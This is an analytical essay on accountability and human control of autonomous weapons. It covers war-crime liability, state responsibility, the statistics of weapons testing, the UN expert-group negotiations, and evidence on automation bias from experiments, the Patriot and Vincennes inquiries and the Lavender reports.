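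A commander who launches near the town without a traffic count might therefore be convicted in a national court that applies the Protocol's standard and acquitted in The Hague. Even the lower standard may not be met, because a person who does not grasp a risk cannot consciously accept it. According to the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, which summarises a 2021 article by Bo, people who work with machines in targeting would often not meet this standard, because the machines change the conditions in which they think and decide.

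A control requirement could affect a commander's guilt by changing what she knows, without changing the definition of the crime. If it obliged the commander to study the error rate and the traffic before launch, and she did so, she could hardly claim later that she was unaware of the risk. Some cases that now look like carelessness would become cases of recklessness.

### Carelessness and the Kunduz hospital

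If the commander never read the test results, she may have failed to take feasible precautions. Spadaro notes that international law does not make that failure a crime in itself, though the commander's state can be responsible for it. National military law can punish negligence or dereliction of duty, but whether it does depends largely on the armed forces.

An American strike in 2015 shows how this can turn out when people control the weapon throughout. On 3 October, an AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew was looking for a building several hundred metres away that the Taliban had seized. The coordinates led to an open field, so the crew searched nearby and settled on the hospital, which roughly matched the description. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, but the aircraft had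 taken off in a hurry without that information.

US Central Command's investigation, published in April 2016, found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The military disciplined 16 people, through measures such as reprimands and removal from command, but prosecuted nobody. It did not regard the attack as a war crime, because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Critics answered that recklessness can be enough to make an attack a war crime.

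At Kunduz, humans chose the target, watched it and fired, so human control does not guarantee punishment. It did help investigators identify the people involved and reconstruct what each had known. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, confirms that criminal cases about the conduct of hostilities are scarce in general. She gives several reasons, including laws aimed mainly at intended harm and a lack of political will. She also cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how commanders can blame poor intelligence for a deadly strike while the staff who estimated the casualties blame pressure from the commander.

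Bo disagrees with Heller's conclusion that this makes the gap for machines less troubling. She argues that the existing gap is not inevitable and that autonomy may widen it by adding more people and more stages at which something can go wrong. She also thinks comparing machine errors with human errors is misleading, since most errors will come from humans and machines working together. This is a fair criticism of the comparison, but it does not show that the gap would be larger.

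### Command responsibility

A commander can also be liable for crimes that other people commit. Suppose a lieutenant launches the munition and the commander is his superior. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, as Spadaro sets it out, a court would need to find that:

- The commander had effective control over a subordinate who committed a crime or was about to commit one, meaning that she was able to prevent or punish it.
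- She knew about the crime, or should have known.
- She failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it or to have it punished.

Some lawyers would treat the weapon itself as the subordinate. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias point out that a commander can direct an autonomous weapon, restrict it to an area and withdraw it, much as she can with a soldier. They add that a commander may be liable even if her subordinate has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity, so a machine's lack of a guilty mind should not matter.

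Spadaro answers that commanders make such decisions about every weapon, and that this does not make a weapon a subordinate. An excuse is an exception for a being that can normally form intent, which a machine never can. A commander also could never fulfil her duty to punish a machine or hand it over for trial. Human Rights Watch agrees that the doctrine of command responsibility fails here, although it compares the weapon to a soldier for the sake of the analysis. Spadaro gives the better explanation, that "effective control" here means authority over people and has little to do with the ability to steer a weapon.

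Command responsibility still applies between the commander and the lieutenant, but it makes her liable only if he committed a crime. If he honestly mistook the bus for a radar truck, neither of them is guilty.

### The second bus

Many lawyers think the legal position changes after the first mistake. Spadaro writes that an initial malfunction puts the operator and the superior on notice, and the superior may then have to withdraw the weapon until engineers have corrected it. Miller, a US Army lawyer, argues in the 2021 article *Command Responsibility* that an unintended strike is truly unforeseeable only the first time.

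That is right about a hidden defect but less helpful for the radar-truck munition, because the tests already predicted occasional mistakes. One destroyed bus is unsurprising over many missions, and the chance of a wrong strike on the next desert mission is still about 4 per cent. If the first launch was lawful at that level of risk, the second probably is too.

An investigation could change this if it found, for example, that the munition mistakes every bus with a certain rooftop air-conditioning unit for a radar truck. A commander who knows this and still launches over a road that these buses use every hour is close to virtual certainty that it will strike one, and even the ICC might convict her. Human Rights Watch asks whether a mistake by one weapon should put commanders on notice about all others of the same model. It should if the fault is in the software because, as Gaeta notes, every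 identical system is likely to have the same flaw. But if nobody can find out why the munition struck the bus, later commanders learn little from the strike, and each can say that she had no reason to expect another one.

### State responsibility

A state can be responsible even when nobody is guilty of a crime. Gaeta relies on two rules. Under the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, counts as conduct of the state. Article 91 of Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation if it violates the Protocol or the Geneva Conventions. The 1907 Hague Convention, which binds the United States, contains nearly the same rule.

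Bérénice Boutin argues that this may not work for a weapon in which nobody can intervene, because the link between the human decision and the violation is too weak. She would instead treat such a weapon as acting under the state's direction or control. Gaeta replies that the rules require only that soldiers used the weapon while doing the state's work, not proof that a soldier caused the violation. She adds that Boutin accepts the decision to deploy a weapon as a sufficient link when an operator has only a limited chance to intervene, but gives no good reason to reject it when the operator has no chance. The gap argument fails on this point, because a state is responsible for what its army's munitions do.

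There must still be a violation, and it is unclear whether the desert bus case involved one, because the commander took every precaution. On the American view of malfunctions it did not, and other lawyers also think that targeting law tolerates honest and reasonable mistakes. Gaeta disagrees, at least about the ban on attacking civilians, which she thinks a state breaks whether or not its soldiers were at fault. If she is right, the state owes compensation for the desert bus. On the American view, the families have no claim under IHL, and they would have none if a human gunner had made the same reasonable mistake.

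Even a well-founded claim may fail. Gaeta observes that armies rarely disclose the facts needed to prove a violation, and opaque software could make proof even harder. Human Rights Watch describes further obstacles in American courts, where the government is immune from claims over combat, events in foreign countries and policy choices, which probably include the choice of weapons. Manufacturers usually share this protection if the government approved a weapon's precise specifications and they did not hide any known danger from the government.

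In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had decided to fire, but US courts dismissed the families' claims under the combat exception. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the victims' families without admitting legal liability. The families therefore depended on their government's willingness to pursue the case.

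### Crootof's war torts

In *War Torts* (2016), Crootof agrees that nobody is directly liable for a crime if no one intended the violation or acted recklessly. She proposes holding states responsible for "war torts" instead of stretching criminal law to cover such cases. War torts are serious violations of IHL for which the state owes a remedy whether or not any individual is guilty. The name comes from tort law, under which people pay for harm they wrongfully cause.

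A strict version, under which the families would not have to prove fault, would cover even the desert bus. It would also give armies a financial reason to buy munitions that make fewer mistakes. Human Rights Watch objects that compensation without fault is not accountability, because it condemns nobody and may not deter. This is a strong objection if the commander was reckless, but it is hard to see whom a court should condemn if everyone acted properly.

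War torts weaken the accountability argument for a control requirement. If the aim is to ensure that someone pays for the harm, a liability rule achieves this directly, regardless of how the munition selected its target. Stop Killer Robots' claim that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control is too strong, because states can be responsible without it, as can people who deliberately misuse a weapon.

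### Control modelled on command

Miller uses command responsibility in a different way from those who would treat the weapon as a subordinate. He would define meaningful human control as the control that commanders need to exercise responsible command. Officers do not control every trigger their soldiers pull, but they train them, set limits on operations and investigate possible violations. By analogy, an autonomous weapon must let commanders do three things:

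- understand what it can and cannot do, and explain this to their forces;
- limit at least the time and place in which it operates;
- investigate why it did something unexpected.

Miller derives these requirements from duties that commanders already have, so a critic could call his definition redundant. It is also partly circular, because it includes any further controls needed to prevent violations of IHL. But the part about investigation goes beyond targeting law. Although commanders must already investigate or report possible violations, no targeting rule requires engineers to build munitions whose choices investigators can reconstruct. Miller thinks that if an army lacks such "understandable AI" and cannot explain a mistake, it will have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

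In the case of the bus with the air-conditioning unit, a record of what the sensors detected would help engineers correct the fault and put the next commander on notice. The Senate committee's draft would require similar records, and neither proposal depends on a human approving each strike.

### Failing to stop the munition

Control can also create liability where none existed. Suppose a commander sees on a video link that the munition is closing in on a bus, and chooses not to press a working recall button. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* introduces another article by Bo, on whether such inaction is a crime. According to Opinio Juris, much depends on whether a legal system treats a failure to act as equivalent to an act, and this equivalence normally applies only to crimes that require a result. It therefore fits the grave breaches in Protocol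 I better than the attack crimes in the Rome Statute.

An officer cannot be charged with failing to recall a munition that has no means of recall, so an army that buys such munitions protects its officers from that charge. A rule requiring a means of recall would remove this protection and expose some officers to liability they do not face today. It would affect only people who saw the danger in time to recall the munition and did nothing.

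More often, a control requirement would make existing liability easier to prove. An order that names the officer, the area, the duration and the expected traffic is evidence of what that officer knew at launch. Lawyers can work out what the treaties require a prosecutor to prove, but they can only guess how many convictions would follow, because that depends on whether governments would bring such cases and how judges would infer intent from a launch order and an error rate. Bo found in May 2025 that nobody had yet faced prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system.

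### Blaming the nearest human

A badly designed requirement could also lead courts to punish the wrong person. Bo cites studies of aviation accidents which found that investigators and the public kept blaming pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying. Madeleine Clare Elish, who did some of this research, calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

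A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging the company, and the backup driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been looking at her phone and could have acted differently, but Uber had designed the system and decided how much to rely on her attention.

The operator who has five seconds and no picture is more exposed to blame than that driver. If she approves a strike on the bus, she lacks the knowledge or intent that a war crime requires, so her approval creates no new criminal liability, but it does give her superiors someone to discipline. A rule that requires human approval without specifying what the operator must be able to see would encourage superiors to blame operators in this way. A fairer rule would place duties on the people who make the important choices, such as the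 officer who sets the search area and the officials who accept a munition without a recall link. It would hold an operator responsible only for what she had the time and information to prevent.

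## Weapons testing and the case for predictability

Supporters of a human control requirement often argue that people must know in advance what a weapon will do, because a commander can avoid only the harm she can foresee. How much anyone can know in advance depends largely on testing, and also on what "predictable" means.

### Three meanings of "predictable"

Statistical reliability is how often a weapon works as intended over many uses. The radar-hunting munition's error rate of one civilian lorry in 1,000 is an example. Foresight of a single engagement means knowing what the weapon will hit on a particular mission, and roughly where and when. Understanding means knowing why the weapon acts as it does, such as which features of a vehicle its software responds to.

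A weapon can be reliable, predictable or explainable without being all three. It is easy to explain why a landmine explodes, but the soldier who lays it cannot foresee who will step on it. A pilot who picks out a tank can foresee what her missile will hit, even if nobody can explain the neural network that guides it. *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (Hua, 2020) uses the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. A human opponent can be almost certain of losing, but can neither foresee the program's next move nor explain it afterwards.

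Understanding how a weapon works is valuable partly because it helps engineers predict its behaviour in conditions they have not tested. If they know that the munition recognises radar trucks by their tall folding masts, they can guess that it might misidentify a lorry with a folded crane, even if no such lorry was tested. Without that knowledge, they have only the results for the vehicles they tried.

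### What a weapons review can establish

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state carries out its own reviews and need not publish them. Some states outside the Protocol also review their weapons. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of 2 September, Ukraine told the expert group that some of these states have effective procedures, while some parties to the Protocol have none.

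A review can establish that a treaty bans a weapon, or that the weapon is indiscriminate in every setting. It can also lead to conditions on use, such as restricting the radar-hunting munition to areas with little civilian traffic. It cannot establish that a particular launch will be lawful, because the reviewers do not know how many lorries will be on the road that day.

In its 2017 paper on weapons reviews, the group Article 36 listed questions that reviewers should ask about autonomous weapons. These include which civilian objects might match the target profile, what could make the matching less reliable in different surroundings, and whether a commander could limit the area and time of use enough to judge the likely strikes. Good answers would give the commander much of the information she needs. But the group stressed that reviewers assess weapons against existing law and do not create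 new standards. It therefore wanted a separate duty of human control for reviewers to apply, which would also make reviews more consistent across countries.

That argument works only if the new duty contains something that IHL lacks. Conscientious reviewers would already check whether users could anticipate a weapon's effects, so requiring only that check would not change what they do, though it could still help with less conscientious reviewers.

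### The arithmetic of clean trials

Suppose a test team shows the munition *n* civilian lorries and it attacks none. If the true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 95 per cent confidence, the team can rule out any error rate that would produce this result less than 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

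Completing 300 trials without a wrong strike therefore supports an error rate below about 1 per cent. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials if no strike is wrong, about 4,700 if one is, and about 6,300 if two are.

The commander's figure of one in 1,000 may come from a single mistake in 1,000 trials, in which case the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4.7 in 1,000. The expected number of wrong strikes could then be about 0.19 in the desert rather than 0.04, and about 9.5 near the town rather than two. If the figure comes from 100 mistakes in 100,000 trials, her estimates are much more reliable. A careful officer would therefore ask for the number of trials as well as the rate.

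Independent trials are hard to achieve. A test team could fly 75 missions over 40 lorries each and count 3,000 trials, but all the lorries on one flight share the same light, dust and altitude. If dust interferes with the sensor, the team has tested the munition in only 75 sets of conditions. Seventy-five flights without a mistake would support only the conclusion that the munition makes a mistake on fewer than about 4 per cent of flights.

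The result also holds only for conditions like those in the tests. Suppose 100 of the 3,000 lorries had folded cranes. The team can then rule out only error rates above about 3 per cent for lorries of this kind. If 200 of the 2,000 lorries near the town have folded cranes, then even with no errors in any of the tests, the team cannot rule out an average of six wrong strikes on those lorries.

Delegates in Geneva disagreed about how the draft elements should describe testing. According to the United Nations transcript of 2 September, Utrecht University objected to deleting the word "variable" before "environments" because it feared that states could then test a weapon in a narrow range of settings that did not match its actual use. Mexico wanted tests to reflect the unpredictability of real combat. The United Kingdom doubted that every weapon needed simulations if other evidence could establish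 how it would perform. Simulations can supply thousands of trials cheaply, but they depend on their designers' assumptions about what the sensors will detect.

### Software updates and enemy countermeasures

If engineers change the part of the software that recognises vehicles, they cannot assume that the error rate from earlier tests still applies. If they updated it every month, they would need 36,000 clean trials a year to prove from scratch each time that the rate was below one in 1,000. They can save effort by running the new version on recordings from earlier tests to check whether it has become worse at familiar tasks. But if they keep adjusting the software until it passes on the same recordings, a pass becomes weaker evidence that it will recognise lorries that are not in them.

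Weapons that learn during use are harder to test. Hua explains that reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, can merge training with operation. After hours of combat, a weapon may then behave differently from how it did in the tests it passed.

A weapon system can also change while its munition stays the same. The group Article 36 gives the example of an armed drone under direct human control that begins to take its firing instructions from a separate computer. It argues that the state should then review the whole system again, even though the aircraft is the same. The draft elements contained a measure on reviewing modified weapons, which Ukraine called an important safeguard. On 3 September the United States said it could not accept the wording, and Russia wanted to delete the measure as redundant, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts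 on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that afternoon's meeting.

US Navy trials in 2025 showed how separately built components can fail together. In August, Reuters reported that an autonomous boat had stalled during a test off California and that another, from a rival manufacturer, had then run into it and vaulted over its deck. In an earlier test, an autonomous boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it. Reuters attributed the accidents to human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. The trials show why testing each component by itself is not enough, though they provide no evidence of how well such boats would recognise targets.

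An enemy creates a different problem, because he can deliberately choose conditions that make the weapon fail. If he discovers that a metal frame on a lorry's roof triggers the munition, he can fit frames to hundreds of civilian lorries. The average error rate on the test range then no longer predicts the error rate in battle. GPS-guided Excalibur artillery shells, which are not autonomous weapons, show how fast countermeasures can work. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that the shells hit about 70 per cent of their targets when Ukraine first used them, but only about 6 per cent six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming.

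### How far IHL already requires foresight

The objection that a human control requirement would be redundant is strong when it comes to harm to civilians. Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I already bans attacks with weapons whose effects users cannot limit as the Protocol requires. Utrecht University accepted in Geneva that no IHL treaty lists predictability as a separate requirement, but argued that the rules on precautions and proportionality assume users can foresee the effects of an attack. Switzerland asked how anyone could comply with IHL without being able to predict those effects.

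Alan Schuller, whose work Hua discusses, turned this into a legal test. Under his test, a learning weapon is lawful if its compliance with IHL is reasonably predictable, and a weapon that passes needs no further human control while it operates. Hua endorses the test but thinks it does not go far enough. Designers can program many learning systems to pursue a goal as well as possible, so she argues that they should make weapons' compliance with IHL as predictable as they can, not just reasonably predictable. She also warns that requiring human approval before each attack, or the ability to override a weapon at any time, could mean giving up a tool for reducing civilian deaths.

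Hua's standard would set stricter requirements for the machine but not for the people who supervise it. This shows that predictability and human control are separate aims. A very predictable weapon may need little supervision, and an officer may approve every strike without knowing what the weapon will do next.

IHL leaves open how much evidence is enough. It does not specify a confidence level or an error rate, and the United States holds that the law of war does not require rigorous testing as such. Suppose two armies have munitions that made no wrong strikes in testing, one over 300 trials and the other over 3,000. For an attack on 40 lorries in the desert, the first army can rule out an average above about 0.4 wrong strikes, and the second an average above about 0.04. Lawyers could argue indefinitely about whether the first army's evidence makes its launch reasonable. A minimum testing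 standard would settle the argument, as the failure rates in the landmine treaty did, and so would add to existing law. But it would be a rule about evidence, and could apply whether or not a human approved each strike.

### Friendly fire and unintended wars

An army may also want to predict what its weapons will do in order to protect its own soldiers from them. The targeting duties do not do this. If the commander's troops capture a radar truck and the munition then destroys it and kills them, the strike does not breach the rule of distinction. In 2003 American Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A rule to prevent such accidents would add to IHL, but armies already have strong reasons to prevent them, so the case for an international rule is weak.

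Escalation is a better reason for a rule, because a mistake also harms other countries. Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait during a crisis, both with weapons that can fire automatically. A missile that hits a warship and kills no civilians may satisfy all three targeting duties and still start a war that neither government wanted. The UN Charter restricts the use of force between states, but it does not regulate how a navy designs or supervises its missiles.

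An error rate that sounds very low for one encounter can be dangerous over a long crisis. If each encounter between the fleets carries a one-in-1,000 chance of an unwarranted shot, and there are 50 encounters a day for 60 days, the chance of at least one such shot across the 3,000 encounters is about 95 per cent.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes how the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used a wargame to explore such a crisis. The game was set in a future confrontation in East Asia in which both sides made wide use of AI and autonomous systems. Players signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had, and the speed of the systems led to unintended escalation. The researchers also concluded that crewed systems might deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones.

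One exploratory game can show how a crisis might escalate but not how likely that is, and players do not face the consequences of a real war. The finding about signals is still troubling, because a government may hand decisions to machines to make its threats more credible. Its own interest in avoiding war may therefore not be enough to keep people in control.

Opposing autonomous systems can also produce results that neither would produce alone. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used programs that set their prices based on each other's. One charged 0.9983 times its rival's price and the other 1.270589 times. Each round of adjustments multiplied the prices by about 1.27, until a textbook about flies was listed for more than $23 million. Both programs were reliable and easy to explain, but neither seller had foreseen how they would interact.

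Two navies would have the same problem with more at stake. One ship's system might switch on its targeting radar when a drone comes close, and the drone's system might treat that radar as the start of an attack. Each navy can test its own software thousands of times, but not against the other's, which is secret. Neither statistical reliability nor understanding one's own weapon solves this problem.

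### Four adjectives in the draft elements

An early version of the expert group's text called on states to ensure that the weapons' effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". The December 2025 version omitted this clause but still prohibited using autonomous weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Human Rights Watch asked the group to restore the clause, arguing that these qualities were essential to meaningful control.

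The words returned in the draft for the final session, in a measure on understanding what the weapons can and cannot do. Nottingham University offered definitions of all four:

- Reliability is the probability that a weapon will function correctly.
- Predictability is the ability to anticipate its behaviour in foreseeable conditions.
- Explainability is the ability to understand that behaviour.
- Traceability means keeping records from which people can reconstruct what the weapon did.

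Traceability differs from the others because it helps mainly after an attack. The United Kingdom thought it so close to explainability that the text needed only explainability. The chair's next draft, on 3 September, instead dropped "explainable" and kept "traceable". According to the United Nations transcript of that morning, the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the terms in this paragraph of the draft as agreed under IHL.

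In the afternoon, the United States said it preferred to delete the clause but was willing to keep working on it. Israel supported deletion because it was unclear what standards the words set or how they related to IHL. Türkiye, which wanted a qualifier such as "reasonably", objected that nobody can guarantee absolute predictability for a learning system, or for any complex system, including a human operator. Pakistan answered that it did not seek absolute predictability, but that people cannot anticipate a weapon's effects unless the weapon is predictable to some degree. These positions are close, and test statistics support both, because enough trials without an error can establish a useful upper limit on the error rate but no number of them can prove that it is zero.

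A more important disagreement was about the purpose of the measures. The United States wanted the text to tie testing, understanding and the reduction of bias to compliance with IHL. Switzerland was open to a closer link, but said that because the paragraph used "should", states could also go beyond IHL where a measure served other purposes. Russia proposed adding a sentence from the group's 2019 report about the risks of unintended engagements, loss of control, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists. If the only purpose is compliance with IHL, a clause on predictability does little more than spell out existing duties. Under the Swiss reading or with the Russian sentence, the measures could also address the risks of escalation and friendly fire. Russia's proposal is notable because Russia opposes new restrictions on these weapons.

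Utrecht University had suggested a way to keep the substance without the disputed words. It pointed out that other paragraphs already covered most of that substance, because they banned weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and set out measures on testing, bias and understanding. Only traceability was largely missing, so the university proposed adding a sentence that asked states to keep operational logs.

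The adopted report kept at least the requirement that people understand the weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said when presenting it the following week that its measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. His summary did not include the words predictability, reliability or traceability, so it does not show whether the report kept them. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

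### Limits on area and time as a substitute

Many military experts reply that users can make a weapon predictable enough by limiting where and how long it operates, without having a person decide on each strike. CNAS's *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) took this approach, asking for limits on autonomy so that a failure would not be catastrophic. Like Horowitz and Scharre's definition, it called for informed human decisions. It also said that people must be able to decide when a weapon should stop, but it did not ask for real-time supervision, which many cruise missiles already lack.

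Unlike testing, such limits work even when nobody knows the error rate. If no civilians are in the search area, it does not matter whether the munition would mistake one civilian lorry in 1,000 for a target or one in ten. A munition with four warheads can make at most four wrong strikes, however an update has changed its software. People control the weapon's effects when they choose these limits. The reply therefore counts against a strict requirement of human approval, but not against every control requirement.

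The limits must themselves be reliable. A small fuel tank limits the munition's range whatever the enemy does, but a boundary set in its software may depend on satellite navigation, which an enemy can jam or falsify. Reviewers would need to test that boundary under jamming before a commander could rely on it.

Limits on area can also reduce the risk of escalation, for example by keeping armed autonomous boats 50 kilometres from a rival fleet. They help less in a narrow strait where the fleets must pass close together, because a single missile could start a war. An officer who must approve the shot might know that the two governments agreed on a truce an hour ago, which the ship's sensors cannot detect. Even if she is no more accurate than the software, waiting for her decision gives the governments time to talk. The delay also gives an incoming missile time to reach the ship, so a navy would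 have strong reasons to resist an approval requirement for its defensive guns, and weaker reasons to resist one for weapons that search for ships to attack.

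## Experiments and battlefield reports on human checks

An officer who must approve each strike protects civilians only if she catches more mistakes than she adds. Supporters of a control requirement generally expect that she will, while some critics argue that human involvement can make attacks less lawful. Most of the evidence comes from decision aids, which recommend targets to people, rather than from autonomous weapons. It is still relevant because requiring a person to approve each strike would turn an autonomous weapon into something close to a decision aid.

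Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies, while algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject its advice despite good evidence that it is right.

### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They practised five times with feedback and then judged ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features hidden. After most answers they received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomised whether the advice was correct.

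Participants changed their answer after 23 per cent of the recommendations. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. If so, a short introductory course for operators might be worse than none. But changing an answer is not always a mistake. During practice, participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser.

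A later experiment measured responses to good and bad advice separately. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, a careful participant could work out the right answer. The cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the civilians in 9.0 per cent, counting rounds in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

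The cadets also responded more to the adviser's quality. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not, whereas the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Military training may explain this difference, but the experiment does not prove it, because the cadets took the test three years after the civilians, when many more people had used AI tools.

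Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would suggest that aversion is a much bigger problem than bias. The figure is probably misleading, because they count every unchanged answer after correct advice as a rejection. That seems to include rounds in which the participant had been right from the start and had no reason to change. With five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, the 236 cadets would have had about 524 rounds with correct AI advice, and the analysis covers 516, nearly all of them.

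Both experiments tested a stronger check than many operators get to make, because participants looked at a picture and gave an answer before they saw the advice. The operator with five seconds and no picture sees only the machine's conclusion. A control rule could likewise require operators to identify a target themselves before the software shows its assessment, though this would take time.

The results may not carry over to combat, where operators are tired, afraid and responsible for real deaths. The task included only friendly and enemy aircraft, with no civilians. The experiments also cannot show whether people or machines are more accurate, because the researchers deliberately made the advice wrong about half the time. The researchers did not test whether people overlook a danger when the machine gives no warning.

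Real decision aids are right far more often, which may make the human checks worse. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In the desert, about one in 50 of the radar-truck munition's reports is false. An operator would on average approve about 49 correct reports before the first false one, and by then she might have stopped looking closely. Near the town, where half the reports are false, she would soon learn to distrust them.

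### What the Patriot and Vincennes inquiries blamed

The Patriot air-defence system tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles, and can fire automatically or on its crew's order. In automatic mode, it is an autonomous weapon under human supervision. In March 2003, a Patriot battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as a missile aimed at its radar. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired on the jet.

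The British inquiry blamed overly broad criteria for classifying missiles, a probable failure of the aircraft's identification transponder, and the battery's lack of communications that would have given its crew a wider picture. It also blamed the crew's training, which had concentrated on recognising threats and included little on spotting false alarms. It thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited. In 2005 the US Defense Science Board examined Patriot's performance in the war and found that the army had trained operators to trust the software. Horowitz and Kahn describe this accident and the later shootdown of an American jet as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by a habit of relying on automatic settings.

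The crew of the *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 while fighting Iranian gunboats, made nearly the opposite mistake. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members nevertheless reported that it was descending towards the ship, and one had linked it to a military code that probably came from another aircraft. Kahn and colleagues write that the crew rejected a correct identification of the aircraft as a civilian airliner by Aegis, but the data it recorded were good evidence of an airliner rather than an identification.

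Fogarty's team concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress, task fixation and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part in the incident. It also recommended changes to how the system displayed altitude. Operators can misread accurate data, so a rule that guarantees them information should also cover how the system presents it.

People ordered the launches at both the Tornado and the airliner, so requiring only human approval would have changed nothing. A rule on training, information and time to decide might have helped the Patriot crew. It is less clear that such a rule would have helped the *Vincennes* crew, who had correct data but misread it under attack.

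Inquiries can show in detail how a human check failed, but not how often checks fail. Governments rarely investigate when an operator correctly ignores a false alarm, though those cases would show how useful a check is. In the American inquiries, the military was also investigating its own conduct.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known account of a nominal check in war concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that produced lists of suspected militants in Gaza. It is a decision aid, since people approved the strikes and aircrews carried them out. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published by the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, draws on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war, and that officers did not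 have to examine the underlying intelligence.

One of the six said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure that it was a man. Abraham also reported that the army knew the system made what it regarded as errors in about 10 per cent of cases. If both figures held for the whole list, it would have contained about 3,700 mistakes, and one person could have checked it in 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Because the check only confirmed that the target was male, it would have let through every man the system had marked by mistake. But only one source gave the 20-second figure, and the error rate measures mistaken names on the list, not the share of civilians among the people killed.

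The army rejected this account in a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

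Human Rights Watch (2024) found material that casts doubt on part of this denial. In a presentation in February 2023, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. The tool learns the characteristics of known suspects and searches the wider population for people who share them. A 2021 book by the unit's commander suggests that these characteristics could include being in a chat group with a suspect or frequently changing phones. Human Rights Watch believes that the tool is Lavender or shares its technology. It could not document when or where the army used such tools, so its findings do not confirm the 20-second checks.

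Kahn and colleagues, citing a *Washington Post* investigation, think the reports of checks lasting seconds were probably incorrect. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence in a target its commanders required. Officers also reportedly set the score above which a person could become a target. If so, the most important human decision was setting that threshold for thousands of people, much as the radar-truck commander's most important decision is where to search. A rule that covered only the last person to approve a strike would not apply to that decision.

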